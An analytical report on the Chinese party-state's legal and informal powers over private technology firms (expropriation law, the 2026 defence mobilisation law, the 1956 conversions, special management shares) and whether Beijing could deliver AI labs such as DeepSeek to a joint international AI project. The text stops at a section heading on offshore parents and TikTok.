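# How China directs and takes over private technology firms, and whether it could deliver its AI labs to a joint project

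## Who holds power over a private technology firm in China?

Most of China's leading AI models come from private companies. According to China's State Council, private firms contribute more than 60 percent of GDP and 80 percent of urban employment, and they numbered over 57 million in March 2025. Their owners raise capital, hire and fire, and compete with one another. But the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it leads, taken as one system of authority) can give a firm orders without owning a share of it, and has sometimes replaced the people in charge.

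The extent of this authority matters for a joint project, a proposed international body in which several states would pool labs, researchers, computing power or models to develop advanced AI together. An AI lab here means a company, or a unit of one, that trains leading general-purpose models. If China joined, its government would have to bring in privately owned labs. The questions are whether it could do so readily and whether a democracy would find this harder.

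Both questions concern what Beijing could do, since diplomacy is nowhere near a joint project. In November 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He said it could set governance rules and boost cooperation, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation. Xi met President Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He asked for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

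### The Party and the government it leads

The Party decides policy in its own bodies, above all the Politburo and the Politburo Standing Committee, and the government carries it out. The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and the ministries report to it. The National People's Congress, the legislature, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws between sessions. The Party controls appointments to the senior posts in these state bodies. Article 3 of the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the statute on how China makes its laws, explicitly places legislation under the Party's leadership.

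Four government bodies matter most to an AI lab.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planning agency. It hosts the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and it coordinates policy on private business.
- The Ministry of Commerce runs trade policy and export controls. In mid-2026 it led unpublished meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, with NDRC officials in the room, according to Reuters' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes.
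- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, and it doubles as the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. It polices online content and data, and companies must clear a government vetting before they launch a generative AI service.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecoms and internet businesses and runs industrial policy for electronics and software.

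No ministry has sole authority over AI, so a lab may have to deal with several. In September 2026, the CAC reportedly intervened after the American lab Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of routing their users' data through its Claude models. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe* cites a report by The Information that regulators had opened a data-security probe. 24tv.ua's *Китай начал расследование в отношении DeepSeek и Moonshot AI*, a second-hand account, identifies the CAC as the regulator that summoned the labs' heads.

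### How the rules rank

Articles 98 to 102 of the Legislation Law rank China's legal norms. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws, and the rules of individual ministries rank below those regulations. Ministry rules rank equally with one another and with the rules of local governments.

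Under Article 91, a ministry's rules may not reduce companies' rights, add to their obligations or expand the ministry's own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Article 11 reserves some matters for laws alone, including the expropriation of private property (permanent compulsory transfer to the state, with compensation) and its requisition (temporary compulsory use). On paper, then, no ministry can give itself the power to seize an AI lab by issuing a rule.

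However, the same statute restrains a ministry acting alone far more than a Party leadership that has decided to act, because it gives the leadership several ways around its limits. Under Article 12, the legislature may authorise the State Council to regulate part of a reserved matter, including property, before any law exists. Under Article 16, it may suspend provisions of a law for a specific matter, within a set period and scope. A bill normally goes through three meetings of the Standing Committee, but Article 33 allows a vote after one meeting in an emergency.

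A company also cannot ask a court to enforce this hierarchy of laws and regulations. Article 108 lists the bodies that may annul each type of rule, and no court is among them. For example, the Standing Committee can annul State Council regulations that contravene a law, and the State Council can change or annul ministry rules. A firm can sue over an agency's decision against it, but a court cannot strike down the regulation behind that decision.

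Unpublished instructions have no formal rank in China's legal hierarchy. Chinese officials and businesspeople use the term "window guidance" for informal instructions to companies, which usually have no stated legal basis. For example, the government reportedly pressed JD.com, one of the country's largest online retailers, to buy goods from exporters for sale at home (The Diplomat, 2025). Such an instruction leaves no text to annul, but a firm that will soon need the same officials' approval has good reason to obey it.

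### Directing, blocking and taking over

The state may want to *direct* a firm to do something, such as remove content, buy a certain product or put its engineers on a national research task. It may want to *block* a firm's plans, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, a listing abroad or the release of a model. Or it may want to *take over* the firm, so that different people own or run it.

These aims call for different powers, and success at one is weak evidence that the state can achieve the others. Blocking is the easiest, because officials need only refuse, and they can usually see whether the firm complied. Beijing forced Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that makes AI agents (The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026). That showed it could undo a transfer of ownership, but not that it could make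 a lab do good research for somebody else. Directing takes continued effort from the people under orders, and an official who tells a lab to join a programme may have trouble judging whether its best researchers are really working on it. A takeover gives the state the firm's shares, offices and bank accounts, but the staff can still resign.

### The main labs

The table covers four start-ups whose main business is building models and four large technology groups that have a model team. "Offshore" means that the company at the top of the group is registered outside mainland China, usually in the Cayman Islands. Many such parents control their licensed Chinese businesses by contract, through a structure called a variable interest entity.

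| Lab (main models) | City | Founder-led or part of a group | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Founder-led | Onshore |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Beijing | Founder-led | Offshore |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM) | Beijing | Founder-led | Onshore |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Founder-led | Offshore |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Hangzhou | Part of a larger group | Offshore |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Beijing | Part of a larger group | Offshore |
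| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Shenzhen | Part of a larger group | Offshore |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Beijing | Part of a larger group | Offshore |

The last column is the least settled. Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are listed in Hong Kong and publish their corporate structures, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and ByteDance are not publicly traded, and a company can move its parent company before it lists.

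Beijing can order a Chinese company to hand over its code, but some labs also depend on chips in foreign data centres, which are under other governments' jurisdiction. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas centres that rent large amounts of such computing power to Chinese companies. Operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA also cites one anonymous person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that in the worst case, with no foreign computing power, the gap between the company's big model launches could grow from about half a year to more than a year.

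### From the platform campaign to the 2025 law

Between 2020 and 2023 the party-state cracked down hard on large internet companies. The campaign began when regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and widened in 2021 with a security review of the ride-hailing firm Didi. The bluntest measure was in a neighbouring industry: in July 2021 the government ordered private online tutoring companies to restrict their business and become non-profits, which wiped out billions of dollars in market value. The legal scholar Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, describes this as arguably an indirect expropriation, since the owners kept their companies but lost most of the companies' value.

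The tone changed in July 2023, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued an opinion in favour of private business, *中共中央 国务院关于促进民营经济发展壮大的意见* (2023), which pledged equal market access and equal legal protection. *New Top Document Promoting China's Private Economy*, a commentary and translation in the newsletter Pekingnology, interpreted the decision to issue it jointly as an effort to shore up confidence. On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium with private entrepreneurs in Beijing and stressed his support for them, according to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The audience included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant.

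*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that AI policy since 2017 has followed a cycle, in which the leadership leans on companies for growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. The paper adds that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 upset this pattern, because technological confidence was rising while the economy was weak. The events of 2026 fit the theory only in part. As Chinese models closed in on American ones, officials sought more control. They discussed stricter review before release and tighter limits on foreign investment in labs (Huang and Li, *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*), and then drafted the October export list. But within about two weeks of that draft, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had approval to deploy models overseas.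 Officials seem to want the power to refuse approval but, for now, to use it sparingly.

### What the Private Economy Promotion Law gives an owner

The Standing Committee adopted the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. In a notice to local officials, *国家发展改革委办公厅关于学习宣传和贯彻实施《中华人民共和国民营经济促进法》的通知* (2025), the NDRC presented the law as a landmark step in carrying out Xi's symposium speech. The drafting had started before the speech. The State Council put a draft out for public comment in October 2024, according to NPC Observer's legislative record, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025).

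The National People's Congress Standing Committee's Private Economy Promotion Law (*中华人民共和国民营经济促进法*, 2025) promises private firms equal legal status with other businesses (Article 3). Officials may expropriate or requisition property only within their legal powers and procedures, and must pay fair and reasonable compensation. They may not levy fines or fees without a legal basis (Article 61). When they seize or freeze assets in a case, they must keep the company's property separate from its owner's (Article 62). They may not use criminal or administrative powers to interfere unlawfully in commercial disputes (Article 63). Article 31, which bears on a joint project, encourages private firms to enter technical cooperation voluntarily, on commercial terms that the parties negotiate.

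Under Article 65, an owner who disputes an agency's coercive measure can complain, ask for administrative reconsideration (a review inside the government), or sue. If officials unlawfully expropriate or freeze property, Article 72 provides for correction ordered by a competent authority, compensation for the loss, and discipline of those responsible.

Under Article 5, owners must also support the Party's leadership, a duty that Shanghai Municipality (2026) repeats in its local regulations. Under Article 35, they should organise their work around the state's overall priorities. The law covers businesses in mainland China that Chinese citizens control. Under Article 77, foreign investment rules also apply to those with foreign money, which include much of the table above.

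Horsley finds little new in the law. She says its weakness is enforcement against the government. Lawmakers dropped a clause from the second draft that would have required the State Council and local governments to report regularly to the legislature on how they treat private business. She also cites a Chinese expert who observes that private firms rarely sue, because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators. The law offers firms nothing when a general change of policy, like the tutoring order, harms them, although China has promised foreign investors compensation for indirect expropriation in more than 150 investment agreements.

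Article 70 comes closest to such a promise. It requires officials who break a policy commitment or a contract in the public interest to compensate the firm for its losses. Horsley reads it as covering only specific commitments to a specific firm. The wording also limits the duty to local governments and their departments, so it does not cover the central bodies that deal with AI labs, such as the commerce ministry and the CAC.

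## Can the state lawfully expropriate a technology firm, and what must it pay?

The Private Economy Promotion Law requires officials who take private property to stay within their legal powers, which in peacetime barely cover an AI lab. China's general expropriation rules let officials take land and buildings, but no statute in force sets out how the state would take ownership of a solvent, operating company. The legislature could pass one within weeks. Since 1 October 2026, a revised mobilisation law has also allowed governments to expropriate civilian resources in a national emergency.

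### Land, buildings and emergencies

Under Article 13 of the Constitution, citizens' lawful private property is inviolable, but the state may expropriate or requisition it in the public interest, in accordance with law, and must pay compensation. The article does not define the public interest or set a standard for the amount of compensation. It also refers to citizens rather than companies, so a founder's constitutional claim rests on the founder's shares.

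Article 117 in China Daily's English version of the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires "fair and reasonable" compensation when the state takes immovable property (land and what stands on it) or movable property (physical things not fixed to land). But Article 243, which grants the power to expropriate, covers only buildings, land that rural collectives own, and other immovables. Lawmakers carried this limit over from the earlier Property Law. Article 42 in China Daily's *Property Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) also covers collective land, houses and other immovables.

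Article 245 allows requisition in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. It covers movable as well as immovable property, so in a real emergency officials could temporarily take a lab's servers. They would have to return them afterwards and pay for any loss or damage. Officials have sometimes stretched this power. In February 2020 the health bureau of Dali, a city in Yunnan province, requisitioned a shipment of face masks on its way to Chongqing. The provincial authorities made Dali return the masks, and officials there were disciplined.

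The state has a complete procedure for expropriating buildings. According to LexisNexis' *Regulations on the Expropriation and Compensation of Houses on State-owned Land*, city and county governments run the process, and they must follow due procedure and publish the results. Owners must receive at least the market price of similar property on the day the government announces its decision. The state could already use this process to take a lab's office, but not its shares, because the procedure assumes a building that an appraiser can compare with similar ones.

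### Shares, source code and model weights

Most of a lab's value lies in things that Article 117 does not mention. The Civil Code treats physical property, shares, intellectual property and data in separate articles, and its rules on expropriation and requisition cover only physical property. Read naturally, the Code does not authorise officials to take a founder's shares, a company's source code or the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training).

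Only a statute can authorise the state to expropriate shares or code. The Constitution protects "private property" and the Legislation Law refers to "non-state property", and these phrases are broad enough to include both. The legislature may therefore pass such a statute, but officials have no power to act until it does.

A statute for expropriating an AI lab would have to name the body that decides, set the valuation method, and specify how shares are transferred to a new owner in the company register. It would also have to say what happens to the company's debts, contracts and foreign subsidiaries. China has similar laws for finance, which let regulators temporarily run a failing bank or insurer, but these laws do not cover AI labs. The lack of such a statute would probably cause Beijing some delay and embarrassment but little else, because the legislature has emergency shortcuts.

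Model weights raise a more unusual problem because they are files that can be copied. If officials requisitioned a lab's data centre and later returned it, they would have met their duty to return the servers but could have kept a copy of everything on them. The lab would have all its property back, but its files would no longer be secret. The Civil Code does not cover this situation, and it is hard to say what fair compensation would be. The problem matters less for DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, so any official can download them. Beijing could not get the company's unreleased work, training code or chips that way. It would also want the researchers, but an expropriation order cannot transfer people.

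Patents have their own procedure under Article 54 of the Patent Law. In a national emergency or in the public interest, the patent office may grant a compulsory licence, which lets someone else use an invention without the owner's consent. The licence is not exclusive, and the user must pay a reasonable fee. This is of little use for taking over a lab, because a patent is already public and a licence doesn't include the code, the model weights or help from the engineers.

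### What foreign owners can claim

Foreign shareholders have firmer statutory protection in Article 20 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020. Under it, the state does not expropriate foreign investors' investments except in special circumstances, when it may do so in the public interest and in accordance with law, with prompt, fair and reasonable compensation. The law counts shares in a Chinese company as an investment, so Article 20 is the closest China has to a general rule on expropriating equity, but it too sets out no procedure.

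Under Article 21 of the State Council's implementing regulation, the state must also act without discrimination and pay market value when it expropriates a foreign investment. An investor who disagrees may ask for administrative reconsideration or go to a Chinese court. Domestic owners have no such promise of market value. If the state expropriated a lab with foreign and domestic shareholders, a foreign fund would have a better legal claim than a Chinese founder.

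Foreign owners may also be able to avoid the Chinese courts, because many of China's investment treaties let investors from the other country take disputes to international arbitration. Treaties from before the late 1990s usually allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation, while later ones, such as Germany's of 2003, open it to investment disputes generally. When AsiaPhos, a Singaporean mining company, claimed that China had expropriated its phosphate mines in Sichuan, a majority of the tribunal held in 2023 that the 1985 treaty with Singapore gave it no power to decide whether an expropriation had happened.

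The United States has no investment treaty with China that provides for arbitration. The two governments began negotiating one in 2008 and stopped in early 2017. An American fund with shares in a Chinese lab would therefore depend on Chinese courts and diplomatic pressure, unless it had invested through a company in a treaty country before the trouble began. The Cayman Islands, where many of the labs' offshore parents are registered, has no investment treaty of its own with China. A Chinese founder cannot use any of these treaties against Beijing either.

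### The mobilisation law of 2026

The emergency powers go furthest, and the legislature has just extended them. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) describes the first update of the National Defence Mobilisation Law since 2010. The revised law defines mobilisation as steps to ensure a rapid shift from peace to war and to turn economic and social strength into defence capability.

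党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) sets out two routes to mobilisation, neither of which requires a war. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee may order general or partial mobilisation when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests", and the president then issues the order. Under Article 14, if the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may take mobilisation measures straight away and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

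Once the state has decided to mobilise, Article 63 of the law adopted by the National People's Congress Standing Committee lets any government at county level or above expropriate or requisition civilian resources if stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. A city district counts as county level, so in principle the government of the district where a lab has its office could do this.

Expropriation was a late addition. The draft that the National People's Congress Standing Committee published in April 2026 allowed only requisition, and it required governments to register what they took, give the owner a receipt, return the property after use and pay fair and reasonable compensation for whatever they could not return. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) interprets the change to "expropriate" as a sign of more permanent control. The word does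 suggest that, but the update wrongly describes expropriation as replacing requisition, since the title of Chapter 10 now lists both. Article 51 of the National Defence Law, as revised in 2020, already allowed the state to expropriate or requisition equipment, vehicles, premises and "other property" for mobilisation.

It is less clear whether these powers cover AI models. The April draft defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. It listed technology, data and software separately, in provisions that required contractors for military research and production to stockpile them and, after mobilisation, required anyone supplying them to such contractors to put those orders first. If "materials" already included software, the drafters would have had little need to list it. On this reading, a government could seize a lab's data centre but would have to obtain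 its models through supply orders. The National Defence Law's phrase "other property" is broader, and officials would presumably rely on it in a crisis.

Reporters asked Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office whether the National People's Congress Standing Committee had made the technology of Taiwanese firms in China subject to expropriation, and how compensation would work. The spokeswoman, Zhang Han, replied that expropriation had clear legal conditions and procedures and that the firms need not worry, but she did not say whether technology counted. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* quotes Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security firm, calling the law "a blank check". That overstates the text, which limits these powers to a period of mobilisation and requires the state to lift the measures once the threat has passed. But courts might not enforce those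 limits. Owners can normally sue over an expropriation decision or the compensation offered, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state such as national defence.

The draft also let governments call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence service after mobilisation, and waive the age limits for people with special technical skills. Those called up would keep their salaries. This power comes closer than any rule on property to giving the state a lab's researchers, but it covers tasks such as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and keeping order. Training models would count only on a broad reading. The draft also exempted people working for intergovernmental organisations where a treaty that China had joined provided for it. Staff of a joint project could perhaps be exempt if the founding states wrote such a clause into its treaty.

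Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese security strategy, argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the law matters before any emergency. She writes that companies such as Moonshot AI already answer to mobilisation planners, and that their models are in effect assets the state can mobilise. The final law partly supports her argument. It requires organisations to complete their preparations in peacetime, and those that officials survey must supply accurate information, which planners could use to find out how much computing power a lab has. But these duties to prepare and report don't change who owns the company.

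The main obstacle to using the law for a joint project is its purpose, which is to convert economic strength into defence capability. Pooling Chinese labs with those of other countries, possibly including the United States, would be hard to describe that way. The leadership could stretch "development interests" to cover it, but foreign partners might object to working with Chinese researchers who had been assigned under a mobilisation order. A new statute would provide a clearer legal basis.

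### The conversion of private industry in the 1950s

China has taken over its private companies before, almost all at once and mostly without expropriation orders. In 1954 the government began turning selected private factories into joint state-private enterprises. State managers came in, and the owners received roughly a quarter of the profits. In early 1956 officials extended the conversions to entire trades. Beijing declared its private industry and commerce converted by mid-January, and most other cities followed within weeks.

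Under the new arrangement, owners no longer received a share of profits. Committees valued each firm's assets, often low, and the state paid the former owners fixed interest of 5 percent a year on that sum. The private shares came to about 2.4 billion yuan, so the interest cost around 120 million yuan a year. The government first promised seven years of payments and later extended them. It stopped paying in September 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, and never repaid the principal.

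Ten years of interest at 5 percent comes to half the assessed value. Because the payments were spread over time, they were worth about 39 percent of the assessed value at the outset, at a 5 percent discount rate. An owner whose factory had been undervalued received an even smaller share of its real value.

Formally, the owners had applied to join, but by 1956 they had little choice because the state supplied their raw materials, bought their output and controlled their credit. The law also gave the state more support then, as Article 13 of the 1954 Constitution allowed it to nationalise land and other means of production in the public interest. The present Constitution no longer contains that wording, although the preamble in China Daily's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) still records the "socialist transformation" of private ownership.

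The 1956 precedent shows that Beijing can change who owns an industry through agreements that owners dare not refuse, and can pay for it slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method would suit an AI lab, because factory owners in 1956 could not take their machines to Singapore and their workers had nowhere else to go.

### What DeepSeek would cost

DeepSeek is a useful test because its valuation changed so much in 2026, when it first took outside money. According to AsiaOne, a Chinese fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent, which implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan for the whole company. A second investor paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21 percent, which implies 357 billion. By mid-July DeepSeek was planning another round at a valuation of about 500 billion.

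The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* also mentions talk in April of a $10 billion valuation, or about 68 billion yuan at the article's exchange rate. A 2025 ranking of start-ups, made before any outside investor had set a price, put DeepSeek at 1.05 trillion yuan, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*.

| Basis for the valuation | Whole company (billion yuan) | A 1% holding (billion yuan) |
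|---|---|---|
| Start-up ranking, 2025 | 1,050 | 10.5 |
| Early funding talks, April 2026 | about 68 | about 0.7 |
| Price of the stake bought by June 2026 | 351 | 3.5 |
| Price sought for the next round, autumn 2026 | about 500 | about 5 |

If the state expropriated the whole company at the most recent price, it would pay 351 billion yuan in June or about 500 billion in autumn, an increase of about 149 billion, or 42 percent. Some of that increase might be new cash from investors, which the state would acquire along with the company. If the 500 billion included 50 billion of new cash, the real increase would be nearer 100 billion.

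The state could afford either sum. China's general government budget is nearly 30 trillion yuan a year, so even the autumn price is less than 2 percent of it. A payment on the 1956 model would cost less. At the June valuation, interest of 5 percent comes to 17.5 billion yuan a year, and ten years of it would have a present value in June of about 135 billion yuan.

These prices are only a rough guide to what a court or an appraiser would accept. AsiaOne cautions that the June figure comes from particular transactions and is not a definitive valuation. Most of the new investors have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years, so they would pay less per share. Liang Wenfeng's controlling stake should be worth more per share than theirs.

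The legal standard matters more than these adjustments, because the gap between standards could be far larger than the 149 billion yuan difference between June and autumn. Liang and most of the other owners are Chinese, so the likely model is the Civil Code's "fair and reasonable" standard, and officials could argue that a fair price is what it would cost to rebuild the lab. Under a mobilisation order, the National Defence Law limits compensation to "direct economic losses", and officials could easily exclude expected profits, which make up almost all of DeepSeek's valuation.

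Compensation would also depend on the valuation date. If lawmakers copied the housing rules, they would value the company on the day the government announced the expropriation, and by then the government might already have pushed the price down. DeepSeek is preparing a listing in Shanghai that needs regulators' approval, and news of September's data-security probe lowered the share prices of listed Chinese AI firms. Investment treaties usually guard against this by setting the value just before the expropriation or just before it became public knowledge, whichever came first. The Civil Code gives Chinese founders no such protection, so officials could delay the listing, wait for the price to fall, and then expropriate the company.

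## What can the state do with a 1% special management share?

A special management share, often called a golden share, lets the Chinese state influence a technology company without expropriating it. The state buys a small stake, usually 1 percent, that carries a board seat or veto rights. In 2021 state investors paid 2 million yuan for 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. The stake gave them a director and strong influence over what ByteDance's Chinese apps publish, but not control of the business. None of the known special management shares is in a stand-alone AI lab.

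### From state media to private platforms

Special management shares began as a way to reduce the state's holdings. In November 2013 the Party adopted a reform programme that proposed trying them at important state-owned media companies. The state could then sell its majority, bring in private money and keep a small stake with enough rights to protect its say over content. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by the American corporate-data company Sayari, says the hope was that media groups would grow and compete abroad without the government losing all influence over them.

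Officials soon applied the idea to companies the state had never owned. In the spring of 2016 they circulated a draft under which the state would get 1 percent of internet companies and a seat on their boards, according to Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* (October 2017). Also in 2016, the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent, a director and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried in January 2023. Some companies expected the plan to fizzle, partly because their shareholders might sue and partly because the stakes would be expensive. In 2017, 1 percent of Tencent would have cost more than $4 billion.

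The CAC wrote the share into its rules for online news in May 2017, which are available in English as DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Anyone who publishes, reprints or hosts news online, including comment on politics, the economy and other public affairs, needs a three-year licence. Article 6 puts providers that meet certain conditions under a special management share system. It does not name the conditions, the size of the stake or the rights attached, and leaves the details to separate CAC rules. Sayari's statement that the CAC ordered all online news providers to adopt the system is therefore too broad.

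The need for a news licence gives companies a reason to sell the state a 1 percent stake. TikTok, which ByteDance owns, told American senators in 2022 that the sale was needed to get a news licence in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *TikTok seeks to reassure US lawmakers on data security* (2022).

### How a company issues the share

The state normally buys its share in a mainland subsidiary, often the one that holds the group's licences, rather than in the parent. The subsidiary increases its capital, the state buyer subscribes for 1 percent, and the shareholders rewrite the articles of association (the company's internal constitution) to give the buyer its rights. Votes in a limited company are normally proportional to capital, but Chinese company law lets the articles set a different rule, so a 1 percent holding can carry a veto.

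Issuing the share from a subsidiary also keeps the price low. When ByteDance's Beijing unit sold a 1 percent stake, it raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner*. The state investors paid 2 million yuan, which is 1 percent of the new figure, so they seem to have bought in at face value.

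State investors paid more in earlier deals. In 2017 they reportedly paid 70 million yuan for 1 percent of Yidian Zixun, a news app, which valued the company at 7 billion. People.cn, the website of the Party newspaper People's Daily, paid 7.2 million for 1.5 percent of Beijing Tiexue, which runs a nationalistic military website. That price implies that Tiexue was worth 480 million. By the same calculation, the company behind ByteDance's Chinese apps was worth 200 million yuan, less than half as much as Tiexue. A subsidiary's equity may be worth little on paper if its profits go elsewhere in the group, but it is hard to imagine a commercial investor getting that price.

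Most of the buyers belong to the China Internet Investment Fund. State-owned banks and companies supplied its money, and the CAC and the finance ministry oversee it. It buys through holding companies whose names begin with Wangtou, short for "internet investment". Local media groups have also bought shares, and some companies have tried to choose their state shareholder. In early 2023 Bilibili, a video platform, was pushing for one from Shanghai, and Tencent wanted one from its home city of Shenzhen. They presumably expected a local shareholder to be easier to deal with than a fund under the CAC.

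### The known deals

The table lists the best-documented deals. They come from company filings, registry records and press reports.

| Group | Company that issued the share | Date | State buyer | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yidian Zixun | Yidian Zixun | 2017 | Beijing's internet regulator and a fund that the CAC co-founded | An official from the Beijing regulator |
| Tiexue | Beijing Tiexue | 2017 | People.cn | People.cn's nominee |
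| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | April 2020 | Wangtou Tongda | The buyer's nominee |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | April 2021 | Wangtou Zhongwen | Wu Shugang |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Shi Yesen |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | January 2023 | Wangtou Suicheng | Zhou Mo |
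| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | October 2023 | Wangtou Zhicheng | — |

The entries for Zhou Mo and Shi Yesen are less certain than some others because reporters and analysts identified them by matching names. A mid-level CAC official is called Zhou Mo, and a former executive at a subsidiary of the Beijing broadcaster is called Shi Yesen. The matches are plausible but not proven.

Sayari also appears to name the wrong Weibo subsidiary. It places the state's 1 percent in Weimeng Chuangke, but Weibo's annual report for 2025, filed with the American securities regulator on *Form 20-F*, shows that two employees own Weimeng Chuangke equally and that the state's 1 percent is in Weimeng Technology. The filing is better evidence because Weibo is legally answerable for it.

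Two people involved in the Alibaba deal told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on the streaming service Youku and the web browser UCWeb.

Tencent held out longest. Regulators had raised a 1 percent stake with it by 2017, and the two sides were still discussing the details in January 2023. Sayari found that a Wangtou company bought into Tencent's subsidiary Shenzhen Yayue that October. Tencent had asked for a Shenzhen shareholder and, if Sayari is right, did not get one.

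### What the state's director can do

The fullest evidence comes from the charter of ByteDance's Beijing unit, which the Financial Times obtained. The state investors may nominate one of the unit's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some issues.

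The state-appointed director has much more power over content. Nobody can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief of ByteDance's Chinese media platforms without his approval. He may also chair the company's content safety committee or choose who does. Under the CAC's 2017 rules, an editor-in-chief has overall responsibility for a provider's news, so the director's veto over that appointment gives him influence over much of the news operation.

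Weibo's annual report describes similar but less detailed terms. The state investor paid 10.7 million yuan, appoints one of three directors, and can veto certain matters related to content and certain future financings. The financing veto is the only documented veto that clearly goes beyond content. According to regulatory filings, People.cn got a director at Tiexue and the job of reviewing everything on the site, and Tiexue pays for the service.

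The evidence on other companies is thinner. One person familiar with the Yidian Zixun deal said that the state's director worked in the company's Beijing office and could veto editorial decisions. There is evidence of a share purchase at Alibaba and Tencent, but the articles of association that would show what rights came with the shares are not public. Kuaishou, a short-video company, has denied that its state shareholder has a veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites.

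### Does 1 percent give control?

The documents support a much narrower claim than the slogan Sayari uses to advertise its research, *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power*. Wu can block a change of editor-in-chief, but on strategy he may have one vote in three. Weibo believes that it still controls Weimeng and includes the company in its consolidated accounts on that basis. Evan Conner, a law student writing for GW Law, writes more carefully that the state uses the shares to exert "control, or at least the option of it". That seems about right as a description of its power over content.

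The state's written rights arguably matter less than who holds them. Company law lets shareholders change the articles by a two-thirds majority unless the articles set a higher bar, so the owners of the other 99 percent could in principle vote to remove the state's rights. They would be foolish to try, because a company that removed the CAC's director would soon need the CAC's approval. Under the 2017 rules, a news provider must go back to the body that licensed it when its shareholding or editor-in-chief changes, and its licence expires every three years.

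But if the state's power comes from the licence, the share adds less than its critics suggest. Beijing could already make these companies obey. In September 2017, before Weibo or Tencent had sold the state a share, regulators fined social media platforms owned by Weibo, Tencent and Baidu for hosting banned content. Officials also halted Ant's listing in 2020 and turned tutoring companies into non-profits in 2021 without needing a golden share. The Financial Times linked the state's later share purchases to a retreat from fines and sanctions, which had scared off foreign investors. On that reading, the state uses the shares as a less visible substitute for punishment.

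The share does give the state a director inside the company. ByteDance's Beijing board must meet at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposes a meeting, so the CAC can learn of a plan and object before the company acts on it, while an outside regulator often hears only afterwards. It is unclear how often the state's directors have used this position, because published accounts describe their powers but hardly ever mention a case in which one of them blocked something.

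### The offshore parent and TikTok

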